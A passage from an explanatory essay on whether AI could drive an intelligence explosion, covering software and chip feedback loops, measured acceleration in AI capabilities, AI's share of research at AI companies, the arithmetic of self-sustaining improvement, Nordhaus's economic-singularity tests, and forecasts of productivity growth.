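The last row applies to an explosion driven by software alone, in which the number of chips stays fixed and AI adds only labour. On these figures, such an explosion would die out.

The calculation assumes that extra labour can partly make up for scarce chips. If it can't, a fixed stock of chips would limit research input, however many AI researchers a company ran. On the other hand, AI researchers might learn more from each experiment than people do. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour replaces computing power from changes in their relative prices, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much their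 progress suffers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

### Software, chip design and chip production

Even if software alone can't sustain an intelligence explosion, AI could also improve the supply of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. The last two columns of the table are the paper's own estimates.

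| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates with this loop alone | Possible gain in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, training data and ways of using a model | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip design | Design better chips and ways of making them | Many months to manufacture the new chips in quantity | 65% | A further million-fold |
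| Chip production | Use robots to build and run chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | A further 100,000-fold on Earth |

"Effective" computing power counts better software as if it were extra hardware. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to automate the loops in this order because software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies already have data on how their own researchers do it. Chip engineers, by contrast, work for other firms and pass much of their knowledge from one specialist to another. The earlier loops would keep running as later ones were automated, so the chance of acceleration rises to 75% with the first two loops and 90% with all three.

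In the slowest loop, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even small improvements to their design would push the returns above 1, unless raw materials became much harder to extract. For chips, Davidson and colleagues use past data in which each doubling of research input produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. They accept that the figure would be lower if AI added thinking but no laboratories.

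These percentages are judgements that assume AI has already automated the whole loop and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes. The 50% for software also relies on estimates of r that mostly leave out the shortage of chips for experiments. If r for software is low, a sudden explosion is less likely, but a slower one that depends on new chips and factories is still possible.

### Faster progress or more spending?

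AI has improved faster in recent years. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, and *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (3.3-fold growth a year) but every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold growth a year).

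The second trend has become hard to measure because METR has too few long tasks. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models passed that length in the spring of 2026. Its tasks are also mostly in software and have clear goals, so a model that completes a 16-hour task might not replace two days of an employee's work.

Both results show acceleration in the strict sense, but not that AI caused it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test for self-improvement that faster progress alone would not pass. Each system in a series must help produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

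Spending could account for how fast Epoch AI's index has risen since 2024. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and staff at the leading companies has grown roughly two- to threefold a year in recent years. Their estimates imply that doubling either training computing power or algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the index should rise about 17 points a year, slightly more than it has.

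Growth in computing power explains the current rate better than it explains the change in 2024, because computing power had already been growing quickly for more than a decade. In 2024, developers began releasing "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can raise the growth rate for a few years even if AI contributed nothing to its discovery.

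### How much of its own research AI does

Company records are more direct evidence of feedback. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide who had led each piece. In a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) from the same month, the company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress caused by AI.

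The two statements are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably also helps with work that people lead, but the pace still depends heavily on the slowest steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that AI's growing part in research does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

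Cunningham and colleagues collect other figures from the companies and their staff:

| Measure | Reported change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | About eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | More lines of code need not mean more progress |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own productivity gain from Claude | About fourfold, in a system card of April 2026 | People tend to overestimate such gains |
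| Technical workers' estimates of their own gains, in a METR survey | 1.4- to twofold | The same |
| Share of research decisions in which Claude did better than a person | From 50% for 2025 models to 64% in April 2026 | Covers one part of research |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power that runs AI coders | Up 100-fold in six months to July 2026 | Measures an input, not a result |

All of these point upwards. The OpenAI figure looks the most dramatic, but a share that rises 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. The figure shows that OpenAI thinks AI coders are worth a great deal of computing power, but not how much the company got in return. Survey answers can also be badly wrong. A METR experiment with early-2025 tools found that AI had made experienced programmers slower, although they believed it had made them faster.

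### Is the loop strong enough?

To judge whether these gains could sustain themselves, Cunningham and colleagues follow them around the software loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models, more capable models add to research effort, and extra effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates without outside help if:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

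They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index. For the next doubling to come as quickly, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

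The economists can estimate this figure only roughly because they have almost no direct evidence on it. Claude gained 16 points between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. If AI gave little benefit at the start and the fourfold gain that staff reported is accurate, productivity rose by about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). On these figures, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

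A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a good deal. With a gain of 9% per point, the left side of the condition is about 0.56, which works like a k of 0.56 in Yudkowsky's notation. The loop would eventually multiply an improvement from outside it by about 2.3, if the three responses stay constant.

The comparison between 9% and 15% could easily shift in either direction. Some estimates put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold rather than threefold. With the same research input, that would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to around 7% a point, so the loop would already sustain itself. But a fourfold gain for each worker raises total research effort by less than fourfold, because research also depends on computing power. If labour has a weight of one-third, as Ho and Whitfill assume, the gain falls from 9% a point to about 3%.

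The average also doesn't show whether the gain per point has changed recently. If the first twelve points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, each of the last four raised it by about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also explain why an acceleration might stop soon after it began. AI may be best at improving parts of the process that are easy to check, and some of these have little room to improve. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Many algorithmic improvements also work best in very large training runs. One study they cite estimates that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, AI might invent good methods that no company has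 enough chips to exploit.

Progress could also be narrow. AI systems might become very good at mathematics, programming and optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the answer, but be much less useful in the rest of the economy. Algorithmic efficiency would then improve faster without economic growth speeding up.

### Six signs of an economic singularity

Nordhaus asked what signs of an economic singularity would appear in economic statistics. By an economic singularity he means that improvements in computing and AI pass some point after which economic growth rises rapidly. In his model, growth can accelerate even if the rate of innovation stays the same. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes a version in which this happens because technology makes capital 10% more effective every year and information capital can easily replace labour.

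It does so because capital gradually takes over more of production. Making capital 10% more effective adds about 3% to output when capital earns 30% of income, and about 6% when it earns 60%.

In the 2015 version of the paper, four of the six predictions Nordhaus tested failed, and the best estimates for those four showed the opposite of what was predicted. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing rather than rising. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were moving in the predicted direction, but slowly. *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarizes the version published in 2021 and gives his conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

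The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now provides monthly updates of three of the six tests in the 2021 version. The table gives its readings for July 2026.

| Test | Why it should happen near a singularity | Reading in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Otherwise a shortage of labour would hold back growth | Not tracked, because timely estimates are hard to make |
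| Productivity growth rises | Output grows much faster than hours worked | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines do more of the work, so their owners earn more | Still rising, "strong evidence" |
| Capital grows faster than output, by a widening margin | Investors keep adding machines | Not tracked, because very productive machines could reverse the effect |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Computers do most of the replacing | Share of equipment back to early-2000s levels, "mild evidence" |
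| More productivity growth escapes the official accounts | New digital products are hard to value | Not tracked yet, for lack of regular data |

The lab tracks 12 indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. Two give strong evidence, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

We can learn little about AI even from the two strong results. The lab simulates how each indicator might have behaved if its earlier trend had gone flat in 2010, and calls a reading strong if it is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations. An indicator can therefore be rated strong just by continuing an old trend. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D in business assets, have done this. The direct measures of growth (output, output per hour and TFP) are all neutral.

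These tests would also be late to detect an intelligence explosion that began inside a few AI companies.

### AI and American productivity

Some economists think that AI has already begun to raise productivity. Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, bases his argument on revised employment figures (Fortune, 2026). The United States added 181,000 jobs in 2025, instead of the 584,000 first reported, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. From these figures he estimated that productivity grew about 2.7%, nearly double its average over the previous decade, and concluded that firms were starting to benefit from years of investment in AI.

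That would be one year at about the average rate of 1950–1970. But official TFP grew only 0.8% in 2025, so much of the growth in output per hour came from more capital and a more skilled workforce. Firms may also have hired fewer people because immigration fell or because they were uncertain about tariffs.

Data on AI use give a rough check on whether AI could explain the extra 1.3 points of productivity growth that Brynjolfsson found. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, reports that the share of American work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If the share rose by three percentage points over the whole of 2025, AI would have had to raise output in those additional hours by more than 40% to explain the extra growth. That is possible for some programmers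 but seems high for writing emails and looking up information, which are among the most common uses at work.

Firms report very little effect from AI so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and co-authors (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Executives would probably notice a transformation, though they may miss small gains, particularly when employees use AI without telling them.

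The uncertainty already affects public budgets. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office added an allowance for AI to its productivity forecast for the first time, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS warns that if recent productivity growth proves temporary, the error could add about $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years.

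### A century of progress in a decade

The boldest forecasts are about AI systems more capable than any firms use now. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If the last century had gone that fast, the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

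Their argument begins with human research effort, which grows about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of running models on it grows about tenfold, so the number of AI "researchers" of a given quality grows 25-fold. They describe this as 600 times as fast as the growth in human effort, comparing a yearly increase of 2,400% with one of 4%. Measured in doublings, it is about 80 times as fast, since AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years. By either measure, total effort would start to grow much faster once AI does as much research as people do.

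They estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to rise 600-fold over those ten years. The research equation gives a similar answer. If technology has been growing at the steady rate that 4% growth in research supports, effort has to rise about 900-fold when λ is 1 and about 2,700-fold when λ is 0.75. The value of r cancels out because it affects the past century and the next decade equally. The forecast therefore requires very rapid growth in the number and ability of AI researchers, but not an r above 1 or a self-sustaining software loop.

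MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would rise ten million-fold in the decade after AI matched human researchers, even without a software loop or larger training runs. That leaves a wide margin, but only if AI can do practically all research tasks. If people still had to do 10% of them, research output could rise at most 100-fold in the bottleneck model with σ at 0.5. Experiments, drug trials and laboratory equipment could limit output in the same way.

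They reply that AI could design far better experiments, replace some of them with simulations and reanalyse old data. To be cautious, they also raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. They add that total progress depends on the average field, not the slowest, so mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. This last reply makes the forecast easier to fulfil but less important. A decade with several centuries' worth of progress in mathematics and no new drugs might count as a century of progress on average, yet it would reduce child mortality far less than 1940–1970 did.

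At 2% a year, an economy grows about sevenfold in a century. Doing that in a decade would take growth of about 22% a year, and forecasts of economic growth are lower. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarises a model by Wachter and Wachter that infers growth from the investment plans of the five largest data-centre companies. Those plans rise from about $380 billion in 2025 to an estimated $1.09 trillion in 2027. To justify that spending, average growth would have to rise from 2% to 7%. Even at 7%, sevenfold growth would take about 29 years.

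The economist Storm (2026) argues in *Russell's Teapot* that the same boom is a bubble. He says the leading AI companies cannot recover their rising costs, competition is pushing down their prices, and AI tools will have a disappointing effect on total productivity. Investment plans can't settle the disagreement, because they show what companies expect, and companies have overbuilt before.

Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 also thought a sharp acceleration unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts gave a median 20% chance, and people with strong forecasting records 8%, that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. In May 2026, however, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. That could happen without a sharp acceleration, because the system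 might build its successor no faster than people would.
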